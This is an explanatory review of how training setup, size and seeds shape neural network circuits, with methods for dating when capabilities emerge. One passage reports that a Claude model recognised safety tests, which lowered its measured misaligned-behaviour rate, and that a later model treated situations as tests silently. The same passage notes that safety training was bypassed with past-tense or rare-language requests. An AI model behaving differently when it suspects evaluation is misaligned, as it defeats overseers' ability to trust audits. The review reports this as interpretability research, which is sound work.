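# How the capabilities and internal structure of neural networks depend on architecture, size and training

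## What can vary in training and what needs explaining

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of them are weights, which start out random and set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Training changes the parameters a little at a time until the outputs become useful. A language model is a neural network that takes text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for every token that might come next.

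Trained networks have abilities and internal structures that nobody designed. One way to find out where these come from is to train the network again with something changed, such as its size, its data or its random starting weights, and see whether the ability or structure still appears.

### How a network gets its weights

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, the loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over many texts. Trott points out in *How a model got its weights* that a network might learn parts of speech, grammatical constructions and word meanings at quite different times, and a smooth curve of average loss would not show this.

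Each training step is an update. In its simplest form the rule is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

where θ(t) stands for all the parameters after t updates and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters the other way. The learning rate η sets the length of the step. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that the experimenter chooses and the network does not learn. Another is the batch size, the amount of text that goes into each update.

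A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. The research group EleutherAI built Pythia, a family of open language models, for this kind of study and released 154 checkpoints for each run. Each run lasts 143,000 updates and covers roughly 300 billion tokens. EleutherAI also released repeat runs that differ in their seed, the number that fixes the random initial weights and usually the order of the data. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows runs of the smallest model, Pythia-14M, with nine different seeds through all 154 checkpoints.

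Few sciences have as much access to what they study as deep learning does. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that an experimenter knows the exact rule by which a network changes and can record every weight, gradient and activation (a value the network computes between input and output). They think complexity is the obstacle to understanding networks, because billions of parameters interact and their path through training depends in subtle ways on the hyperparameters.

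### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the token embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

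Attention heads move information between positions. The output of a head at position i is

outputᵢ = O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, the matrix V selects what to copy from it, and O determines how to write that at position i. Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and for each i the shares add up to one. The head sets these shares by comparing a "query" from position i with a "key" from every position that i can attend to, and the best matches get the most attention. Where a head copies from is therefore separate from what the copying does, so researchers can study each on its own.

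Feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They are harder to interpret than attention layers, and Elhage and colleagues left them out of the small models they analysed. Normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size before it enters a layer. This is a minor detail for many purposes, but it matters when a few values in the vector are hundreds of times larger than the rest, because rescaling then shrinks all the others.

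### An example: the induction head

If token A is followed by B in a text and A later appears again, B is a good guess for the next token, whatever A and B are. An induction head is an attention head that, at the later A, attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. This pattern is usually written [A][B] … [A] → [B].

A model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and must predict the next token. In this example, each word is one token.

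1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each position to the next. At the position of "sat", the residual stream now also records that the preceding token was "cat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "cat". The best match is the key at "sat", since that key now includes "cat".
3. The head attends to "sat" and copies it, which raises the logit for "sat" as the next token.

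A single attention layer cannot do this because, without the earlier head, the key at "sat" contains no information about the word before it. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models instead rely on crude, fixed associations among three tokens. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tests for induction heads by giving the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeating it, so that knowledge of ordinary language can't help. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one (prefix matching) and its output raises the logits of the tokens it attends to (copying). This definition specifies the head's behavior but not the mechanism behind it. That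 is sensible because Elhage and colleagues note a second possible mechanism, which uses positional information, in models that store it in the residual stream.

### Causes and things to explain

An experimenter can change a network's architecture, its parameter count or its training setup. Architecture means the kinds of parts and how they connect, such as whether there are feed-forward layers or where normalisation sits. Parameter count, the network's size, can't be varied entirely on its own, because more parameters must come from wider layers or more layers, and two networks of equal size can differ in shape. The training setup is everything else that is fixed before training starts: the data, the loss, the optimizer (the exact form of the update rule), the hyperparameters and the seed.

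The thing to be explained may be a behaviour, an internal representation or a circuit. A behaviour is visible in the model's outputs, such as continuing a repeated sequence correctly. An internal representation is information that the network holds in its activations, such as the record at "sat" that the previous token was "cat". A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour, here the previous-token head and the induction head. A model can continue repeated text without this two-head circuit, and it can hold information that no later layer uses. Showing that a change of batch size or data affects the behaviour therefore does not establish what happened to the circuit.

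### Why one finished model is weak evidence

Much of what researchers know about circuits comes from single networks, often GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads. A popular test task is indirect-object identification. Given "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coin to", the model should continue with "Anna". *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how many heads carry the answer. The researchers ran a model on two prompts that call for different names, copied the outputs of a few chosen heads from one run into the other, and checked whether the model's preferred name switched. A set of heads passed if the name switched for more than 90% of prompt pairs.

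GPT-2 Small needed three heads, while five other models with the same architecture but different seeds needed two each. All six were at least 98.9% accurate. The seed may not be the cause of this difference, since the five models share a training recipe and all needed the same number of heads. He and colleagues provide cleaner evidence on seeds from ten runs of one Pythia-160m recipe. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, three needed three, and in the last run the smallest set they found had five. The number of heads doesn't rise or fall steadily with size either. In one family of models, recalling a country's capital took three heads at 0.5 billion parameters, exactly two at 1.5 billion, and three at 3 billion.

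Some of this comes from the cutoff, since a small drift across the 90% line changes the count by one. But the cutoff cannot explain the change within one Pythia run. From update 20,000 onwards, accuracy on the task stayed between 94% and 100%, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. A researcher who examined the model at one checkpoint would have described a different circuit from a researcher who examined it at another, and neither could have detected the difference from accuracy alone.

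*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the practical example of a model trained on data about one disease. If a circuit in that model vanishes when someone retrains the model from other starting weights, the circuit is specific to one training run, and it would be a mistake to treat it as an insight into the disease.

It is also less clear than it seems what finding "the same" circuit twice would mean. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so "layer 3, head 1" has no fixed meaning across models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components of two models might correspond: they do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. A finding can hold in one of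 these senses and fail in another. Trott looked at heads that attend to the previous token, across nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. They emerged at about the same time everywhere, near update 1,000, while their positions varied much more. (Trott measured where the heads attend, which is weaker than showing what they do.)

Researchers can also misjudge causes when they study only a single finished model. Some networks that classify images contain neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), the researcher Naomi Saphra says that performance improved when experimenters prevented such neurons from forming during training, so their presence in a finished network does not show that the network needs them. Saphra compares them to vestigial organs, left over from an early stage of development. Switching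 a neuron off in the finished network would not have shown whether the network needed it, because the rest of the network developed around it and may perform worse without it for unrelated reasons.

### Should a science of AI study training?

Saphra and other researchers have also turned this into a research programme. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that a model is a snapshot of a process and that a science of AI has to study the process. The title refers to film crews leaving problems on set to be fixed in editing. The paper argues that AI developers do much the same when they train on vast, lightly curated data, find behaviour they dislike, and train the model a bit more to suppress it. Such repairs are often brittle. Users have got around safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense or in a language that is rare in the training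 data.

Biderman and colleagues propose three tests of progress, each harder than the one before:

- **Predict.** Forecast a property of a model from its training setup, before the run ends and ideally before it begins. Developers can already do this for the loss, using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller runs. Forecasts of capabilities, biases and safety-relevant behaviour lag well behind.
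- **Intervene.** Notice during a run that it is heading somewhere bad, and redirect it. If a model is starting to memorise private text, the developer could change the data before the memorisation sets in.
- **Design.** Choose the properties first and then build a training procedure that reliably produces them. Suppose an image generator should show women in each profession at the rate found in US labour statistics. Matching that rate in the training data does not achieve it, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does.

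Passing these tests would still not amount to understanding, as they admit. Someone could predict by fitting a curve, or design by trying thousands of settings, without knowing why either worked. They also ask researchers to state explicitly what they treat as noise. Averaging a result over seeds assumes that the differences between seeds do not matter, but for some questions those differences are what needs explaining.

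Repairs made after training often fail, as is well documented, but the argument does not show that a science of training would have produced better ones. By the three tests, such a science has made little progress on anything other than the loss.

Researchers who work on the safety of current systems object more directly that they need to know about the model people are about to use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why a team at Google DeepMind gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks and turned to problems with measurable benefits. In its leading example, Anthropic ran its standard tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found that the rate had dropped to 0%. But the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition,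 the rate rose to about 8%.

That did not require a second seed, because the question was about one set of weights. Retraining a frontier model to see whether the result recurs would be enormously expensive and would answer a different question. The methods can carry over to the next model even when the findings do not. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated activations into readable text while auditing a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it.

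*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks and towards uses that could matter within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write catches less.

Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term safeguards are often necessary, and the pragmatists' approach seems clearly right for deciding whether to release a particular model. Their case is weaker for prevention. An audit holds for the weights that the auditors examined, and He and colleagues' Pythia run shows how much a mechanism can change with further training while accuracy stays the same. Lindsey's own list of needs includes tracing unwanted behaviour to its root causes and anticipating how future training will shape a model's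 alignment. Studying finished weights can meet those needs only in part.

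## Designing an experiment that retrains a network

Researchers who retrain a network to find out what causes a capability must decide which settings to change, what to hold equal across network sizes, how many times to repeat each run and how often to save the weights. Cost affects all these decisions, because settling the question often takes more runs than anyone can afford.

### One setting at a time or every combination

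Suppose an experimenter wants to study four hyperparameters at three values each. Changing one hyperparameter at a time, while keeping the others at their baseline values, takes 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 runs, including the baseline. A full grid, with one run for every combination, takes 3⁴ = 81. With five seeds per configuration, the totals rise to 45 and 405.

The nine runs show what each setting does near the baseline, but not interactions, where the effect of one setting depends on the value of another.

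A sensible compromise between running a full grid and varying one setting at a time is to run small grids for the pairs of settings most likely to interact. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) in effect did this in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, which investigated why some large models lose accuracy under quantization (here, storing weights and activations as 8-bit integers to save memory). They studied three values of weight decay (a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each update), four rates of dropout (switching off random neurons during training), gradient clipping on or off, and two number formats. The full grid would have taken 48 runs of a model with 6 billion parameters, each lasting about three days on 128 processor cores. Instead, they varied one setting at a time but changed the baseline where they expected settings to interact. For example, they tested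 clipping at a very low weight decay, so that strong weight decay would not hide its effect.

They then used only the best recipe at 52 billion parameters, where a single run takes about 20 days on 2,048 cores. That run shows that the recipe works at that size, but not which of the four settings mattered there, because they trained no model of that size with a worse recipe.

A full grid is feasible when each setting has only two values. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, compared two sets of rules for adjusting a network as it gets wider. They tested all 2⁴ = 16 combinations of the four settings on which the two sets differ. Raising the learning rate of the normalisation layers made training less stable under one set of rules, but lowering it made almost no difference under the other. Changing one setting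 at a time would therefore have led to different conclusions about those layers depending on the starting set. To cover the full grid, they ran each configuration with only one seed.

### What to hold equal when size changes

Two networks of different sizes can't be equal in everything else. The experimenter can train both on the same number of tokens or with the same amount of computation, or compare them at the same loss.

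The usual estimate of training compute, in arithmetic operations, is

C ≈ 6NT

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network computes its output, and working out the gradient costs about twice as much again. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the formula for dense models, in which every parameter outside the embeddings works on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its feed-forward blocks, N counts only the parameters that are active for a given token.

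The formula leaves out the compute used to compare queries with keys. A fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) is 12% to 13% higher for two Llama 2 models, a difference that rarely matters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) shows that leaving the output layer out of N causes a large error for small models. The smallest model in the original Pythia suite has 70 million parameters, of which only 19 million lie outside the embedding and output layers. The output layer adds about 26 million that are used in the computation, so an estimate based on the 19 million would miss more than half of the compute.

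At equal compute, a model ten times larger is trained on a tenth as many tokens. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. With the same compute, a model with 10 billion parameters can be trained on only 20 billion tokens. If a capability takes 50 billion tokens to appear at any size, only the smaller model will have it, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the larger size prevents it.

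Training every model on the same number of tokens avoids this problem. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) gave every model the same 300 billion tokens in the same order and with the same batch size. But the 70-million-parameter model then saw about 4,300 tokens per parameter, while the 12-billion-parameter model saw 25, so they finished at very different stages of learning. The unit of training time can also matter. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), larger batches make induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens.

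Matching networks on loss is an attempt to compare ones that have learned the same amount. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested their checkpoints on 12 tasks. When they plotted performance against loss, the points from all three sizes fell on the same curve. They kept the data, tokenizer and architecture fixed. Losses are comparable only if the data and tokenizer are the same. For example, a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes each token harder to predict, which puts its losses on a different scale. Architecture may matter less. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that Mamba models, which don't use attention, had similar losses to Llama models on downstream tests when their losses on the pretraining data matched.

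Training loss does not always predict downstream performance. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a wide model with 64 layers reached a clearly lower training loss than a narrow one with 256 layers after both had trained on 250 billion tokens, but it did slightly worse on downstream tasks. *Nexus* (2026) reports better downstream results at nearly the same loss from changing only the optimizer. Equal loss is even weaker evidence of similar internal structure, because He and colleagues saw a circuit change while accuracy stayed the same.

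Loss is also a result of training that the experimenter does not set. Induction heads lower the loss when they form, so comparing models at equal loss may remove part of the difference under study. It is safest to save enough data to plot when a structure appears against both tokens and loss. If larger models acquire the structure after fewer tokens but at the same loss, size probably acts by speeding up learning in general.

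### Why the learning rate has to change with size

In the usual setup, the best learning rate depends on the network's width, the number of values in each layer's vector. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) trained simple image classifiers at widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best rate shifted about tenfold. In the widest network, the rate that suited the narrowest either gave very bad results or made training fail. An experimenter who uses one rate at every size may therefore mistake the effects of poor tuning for effects of size.

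The reason is simple. Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every update. A unit in a hidden layer adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If the weight changes line up with the inputs, their effects add instead of cancelling, and the unit's output changes by about ηn. Doubling the width then doubles the effect of every update. Maximal update parametrization, or muP, is a set of rules that corrects for this, so that an experimenter can tune a narrow network and copy the settings to a wide one. When the width grows by a factor of m, the rules for Adam are:

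| Part of the network | Variance of initial weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden weight matrices | divide by m | divide by m |
| Output layer | divide by m² | divide by m |
| Normalisation and biases | – | unchanged |

The token embedding needs no correction because the network looks up each token's vector instead of summing over the width. Attention heads divide the query–key product by d, the length of those vectors, instead of the usual √d, because trained queries and keys line up better than random vectors do. With these rules, *Tensor Programs V* tuned a model with 40 million parameters, transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of that size. Tuning used 7% as much compute as the final training run. The theory covers only width. The evidence for transfer across depth, batch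 size and training length is experimental, and the paper lists weight decay and dropout as settings that do not transfer.

Later tests have found muP useful but have undermined the explanation for it. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, start from the identity

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = a × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

The left side is the relative change in a layer's output after an update, and ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ is the relative change in its weights. The factor a measures how well the update lines up with the inputs, relative to how well the existing weights do. The derivation of muP assumes that a grows as √n, so wider networks need smaller relative updates. In Llama-style models, Kosson and colleagues found that a soon fell to about 1 at every width, after which the relative updates should not depend on width. With weight decay of strength λ, relative updates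 settle at a level proportional to √(ηλ). So when muP divides η by m, the experimenter has to multiply λ by m to keep the product fixed. Without that adjustment, learning rates transferred poorly in their longer runs. On their account, muP helps mainly by making the first updates smaller.

Kalra and Barkeshli give most of the credit to a different part of muP. Their standard setup lowers the learning rate of every layer as width grows, including the embedding. Keeping the embedding's rate constant was enough to match muP, in models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found no gain from a separate embedding rate, and muP did worse than a simpler method in their largest tests. They searched for the best rate at four sizes from 550 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted

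η = 38.46 × N^(−0.222) × T^(−0.351)

They then trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Models trained with the fitted learning rate scored higher on two exam benchmarks than models trained with settings that muP transferred from a smaller model. By this formula, the best learning rate falls by 40% with ten times as many parameters and by 55% with ten times as many tokens.

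The best learning rate under muP still depends on training length. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that it falls with the cube root of the number of updates, so a run eight times as long needs half the rate. Depth needs its own correction. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best rate fell from 0.016 at 8 layers to 0.008 at 24 without that correction, and stayed nearly constant with it. There is no agreed rule for batch size, and *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes published formulas that contradict one another.

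muP gives a good first guess at the learning rate for each size, but in an experiment about causes the guess still needs checking. Training each size at three or four learning rates around that guess shows whether a difference between sizes remains after retuning.

### How many seeds

Some results are bimodal across seeds, meaning that runs that differ only in seed fall into two groups, typically success and failure. If each run succeeds with probability p, all n runs fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3, the chance that every run fails is 34% for three runs and 3% for ten. At that success rate, nine runs are enough for at least a 95% chance of one or more successes.

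Three failures in a row are therefore weak evidence that a network can't learn something, because at the usual 95% level they are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. Ten failures lower that limit to 26%. Comparing two success rates takes far more runs. An experimenter needs about 93 runs of each kind to have the conventional 80% chance of telling 30% from 50%. This is why Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from hundreds of seeds, and reset only the last layers of larger ones before training them further. They also point out that using the same seed for a small and a large network doesn't give them matching initial weights.

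For results that vary by degree, the number of seeds needed depends on the size of the effect relative to the spread between runs, and halving the effect quadruples that number. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times and estimated from the spread that detecting a difference of 6.3 percentage points would take about 11 seeds per condition, and 3.2 points about 40.

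Average loss varies much less. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained sets of five models with 300 million parameters each. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Either source of randomness alone produces nearly all of the spread, so fixing the data order barely reduces it.

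Few large experiments have enough repeats. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeats are uncommon in large comparisons of pretraining methods, and cites work at 1 to 8 billion parameters with one run per method. In one of its own configurations, training broke down for one of three seeds. Three seeds can be enough for large effects. They confirmed large gains on two benchmarks at 3 billion parameters in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), while a small effect on grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

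### How often to save the weights

An experimenter can date an event only to the gap between two checkpoints. Since much happens early in training, it makes sense to space checkpoints by a constant ratio at first. Pythia has checkpoints at updates 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then at every thousandth update. Its checkpoints are therefore about a factor of two apart until update 2,000, while the late ones are very close together in ratio. The early spacing is coarse for studying induction heads and previous-token heads, which emerge at around update 1,000. Dating an event to within 10% anywhere between updates 10 and 100,000 would take about 97 checkpoints spaced at a constant ratio.

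The public checkpoints of other models start too late to study early training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared three models with about 1 billion active parameters. Pythia's first checkpoint after the start of training is at 2 million tokens, but the earliest public one is at 2 billion for OLMo 1B-0724 and at 20 billion for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Xu dates OLMoE's induction heads to that 20-billion-token checkpoint, but this is only an upper limit, and the heads may have formed after a tenth as many tokens. In the early Pythia checkpoints, some attention values are too small to represent in 16-bit arithmetic, so Xu had to use 32-bit arithmetic.

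A mid-run checkpoint also differs from a shorter finished run, because most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, which improves the model. *EvoLM* (2025) took checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens from a 160-billion-token run and found that they did consistently worse than models trained on full schedules of those lengths.

An experiment can use less compute by starting from saved weights and repeating only the last part of training. For the *Pythia* paper, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, and measured less gender bias on a targeted benchmark. This isolates the effect of the late data, but it doesn't show what the same change would do at the start of training.

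### What the public suites can test

Most researchers can't train many language models, so they use suites that others have released. PolyPythias, the repeat runs of Pythia, cover five sizes. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found that two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were unusual, with sudden spikes in the loss. Someone who picked three of those ten at random would miss both 47% of the time. They also describe two older suites: MultiBERTs, which repeats the training of one model that fills in missing words, and a set of GPT-2 models with 600 checkpoints per run. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses newer models: OLMo-2, OLMo-3, and the LLM360 project's Amber and Crystal.

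| Suite | What varies | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Size, 70M to 12B; duplicates in the data | Seeds; size separately from learning rate |
| PolyPythias | Ten seeds per size, 14M to 410M | Larger models; initial weights separately from data order |
| MultiBERTs | 25 seeds | Size; next-token prediction; development in most runs, as only five have intermediate checkpoints |
| GPT-2 runs | Five seeds at each of two sizes | Trends across many sizes |
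| OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 | Size, 1B to 13B; model generation | Seeds |
| Amber and Crystal | Data mixture, at 7B | Seeds; size |

Pythia's learning rate falls from 0.001 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.00012 for the largest, so any difference between those two models could come from either size or learning rate. In the GPT-2 suite, one seed has a known problem with its medium-sized model, and *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) left that seed out for this reason.

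Comparisons between suites are harder to interpret. Xu compares Pythia with OLMo to test the effect of training data, since both are dense models of about the same size. But OLMo also uses a different variant of the architecture, has twice as many attention heads per layer and was trained on ten times as many tokens. The same objection applies to comparing Pythia with Qwen2.5, another model family. None of the suites in the table varies learning rate, weight decay or batch size while holding the rest fixed, so measuring the effects of those settings requires training new networks, usually small ones.

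## Measuring when a capability or structure appears

Researchers measure a quantity, such as accuracy or an attention head's score, at saved checkpoints and plot it against training time. To compare runs, they reduce each curve to a single point in training, called its onset. They use several rules to choose this point, which can give different onsets for the same curve.

### From a curve to a date

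The simplest way to define the onset is as the first checkpoint whose score reaches a fixed threshold. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* instead fits three straight segments to the score curve and defines the onset as the point where the flat early segment meets the rising one. The fit gives the slope of the rising segment separately, so a late start isn't confused with a slow rise.

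In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct next token for one prompt was also the most probable. They assumed that once a model gets the answer right, it continues to do so, which let them use a binary search. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, discarded the half that couldn't contain the onset, and repeated the process on the other half. This takes about eight tests for Pythia's 154 checkpoints. Because the onset lies somewhere between the last wrong checkpoint and the first right one, they recorded the midpoint.

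Suppose a model gives these probabilities on one prompt (the numbers are invented):

| Update | 0 to 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Strongest rival | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The first knot is at update 3,000. The correct token overtakes the competing token between updates 4,000 and 5,000, so the midpoint rule gives 4,500. A threshold of 0.5 gives 6,000, and one of 0.9 gives 8,000. Someone who dated one run by its first knot and another by the 0.5 threshold could therefore find a twofold delay between identical networks.

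Accuracy has a built-in lag. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads*, it rose slightly later than the scores of the heads themselves, because the correct token can climb from 50,257th place to second without any effect on accuracy. If a researcher dates a head by its attention and the capability by accuracy, the head will tend to come first even when both improved together. (Some researchers go further and argue that all-or-nothing metrics create jumps that are not there.)

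Baherwani and colleagues checked that their models did not revert, but on other tasks performance can fall during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested indirect-object identification as a choice between two names, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy first fell below 50%, reaching its lowest point at update 2,000 in models with 160 and 410 million parameters. A checkpoint before the low point can exceed 50% by luck, so the paper dates the recovery to the first checkpoint above 50% after the low point. A capability can also fade late in training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) gives the example of Pythia-70M, which gets worse at induction.

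One remedy is to fit a smooth curve to all the checkpoints. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) lists the first checkpoint past each threshold. For accuracy, it also lists the point where a fitted S-shaped curve crosses the threshold, because the score can fall back after first crossing it. Another remedy is change-point detection, which *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies to a measure of grammatical sensitivity. CUSUM, one of the paper's methods, adds up the curve's deviations from its average and finds where the running total reverses direction. This needs no threshold for the score, but the running total reverses direction on almost any curve, so the method also needs a test of whether anything really changed.

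The wide gaps between Pythia's early checkpoints limit how precisely any rule can date a change, so *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained the 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 updates for the first 20,000. For most comparisons, it is enough to apply one rule throughout and check that the order of events stays the same under a different rule.

### Loss split by token type

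The scores described so far require the researcher to know what to look for. Whole-network statistics are meant to detect changes more generally. The most basic is the loss on a fixed set of texts, averaged separately for each kind of token, such as tokens that complete a repeated sequence.

Without the split, even a large change can be hard to see in the overall loss. If induction can predict 2% of tokens and the loss on those falls from 5 to 2, the overall loss falls by only 0.06.

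Baherwani and colleagues show the effect in a one-layer transformer that reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 more. Each output bit depends on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd or even. The total loss has long plateaus and sudden drops. They plotted the loss for each output bit separately and found that the total dropped when the network learned the rule for a single bit. The order in which the network learned the bits differed between random seeds.

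Loss on ordinary text can usefully be split by token position. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) subtracts the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th. The more negative the result, the more the model gains from the extra context. But the result would also become more negative if predictions at the 50th token got worse. Any split can only reveal changes in the categories the researcher chose, and it doesn't show which components produced them.

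### Attention entropy

Attention entropy takes in the shares of attention that a head gives from one position and measures how spread out they are:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ log Aᵢⱼ

An attention head has an entropy of zero if it attends to a single token, and log 100, or about 4.6, if it divides its attention equally among 100 tokens. In Baherwani and colleagues' bit task, one of the sudden drops in loss came with a sharp fall in the entropy of two heads, which had shifted from attending almost uniformly to focusing on the three relevant input bits.

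Low entropy shows that a head's attention is concentrated, but not where it goes. An induction head that has found its match has low entropy, but so does a head that puts all its attention on an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. Xu warns against confusing the two when dating the formation of induction heads, and found that one method ranked heads that attend to the first token above those that perform the task.

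The order of averaging also matters. Baherwani and colleagues average the attention over many inputs and then compute the entropy, which suits their task because the relevant positions never change. In ordinary text, an induction head attends sharply to a different position each time, so its averaged attention looks diffuse. It makes more sense in that case to compute the entropy for each input and then average.

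### The effective dimension of activations

A residual stream with 512 numbers per position may in practice vary along only a few directions. To measure this, researchers collect activations for many tokens, subtract the mean and find the variance along each principal component, the perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Dividing by the total gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to one, called the spectrum. Two common formulas turn the spectrum into an effective number of dimensions:

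exponential of spectral entropy = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

participation ratio = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

If k directions have equal shares, the exponential of the entropy and the participation ratio both equal k. For the spectrum 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, the entropy is 0.5 log 2 + 0.5 log 4 ≈ 1.04, and its exponential is 2.83. The squares sum to 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375, so the participation ratio is 1/0.375 ≈ 2.67. The participation ratio is never higher than the exponential of the entropy, because squaring gives large shares more weight.

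Both formulas can undercount the directions a network uses when one direction has most of the variance. If one direction has 99% of the variance and 99 others share the rest equally, the results are 1.11 and 1.02, although the network may use all 100. A few extremely large activations can cause this, and the ratio of the largest activation to the median detects them more directly.

Subtracting the mean can also hide a collapse, in which the internal vectors for different tokens become nearly parallel. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) reports that this happens in small transformers while the loss is on a plateau. If the vectors also have similar lengths, subtracting the mean removes what they share, and the effective dimension describes only the small differences that remain. Those differences could be spread over many directions, so the effective dimension might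 be high even during a collapse. Plotting the average angle between vectors as well would reveal the collapse.

A change in effective dimension shows only that the activations have been rearranged, not that any later layer uses the new arrangement.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. It uses the loss to measure how freely the weights can change near their current values.

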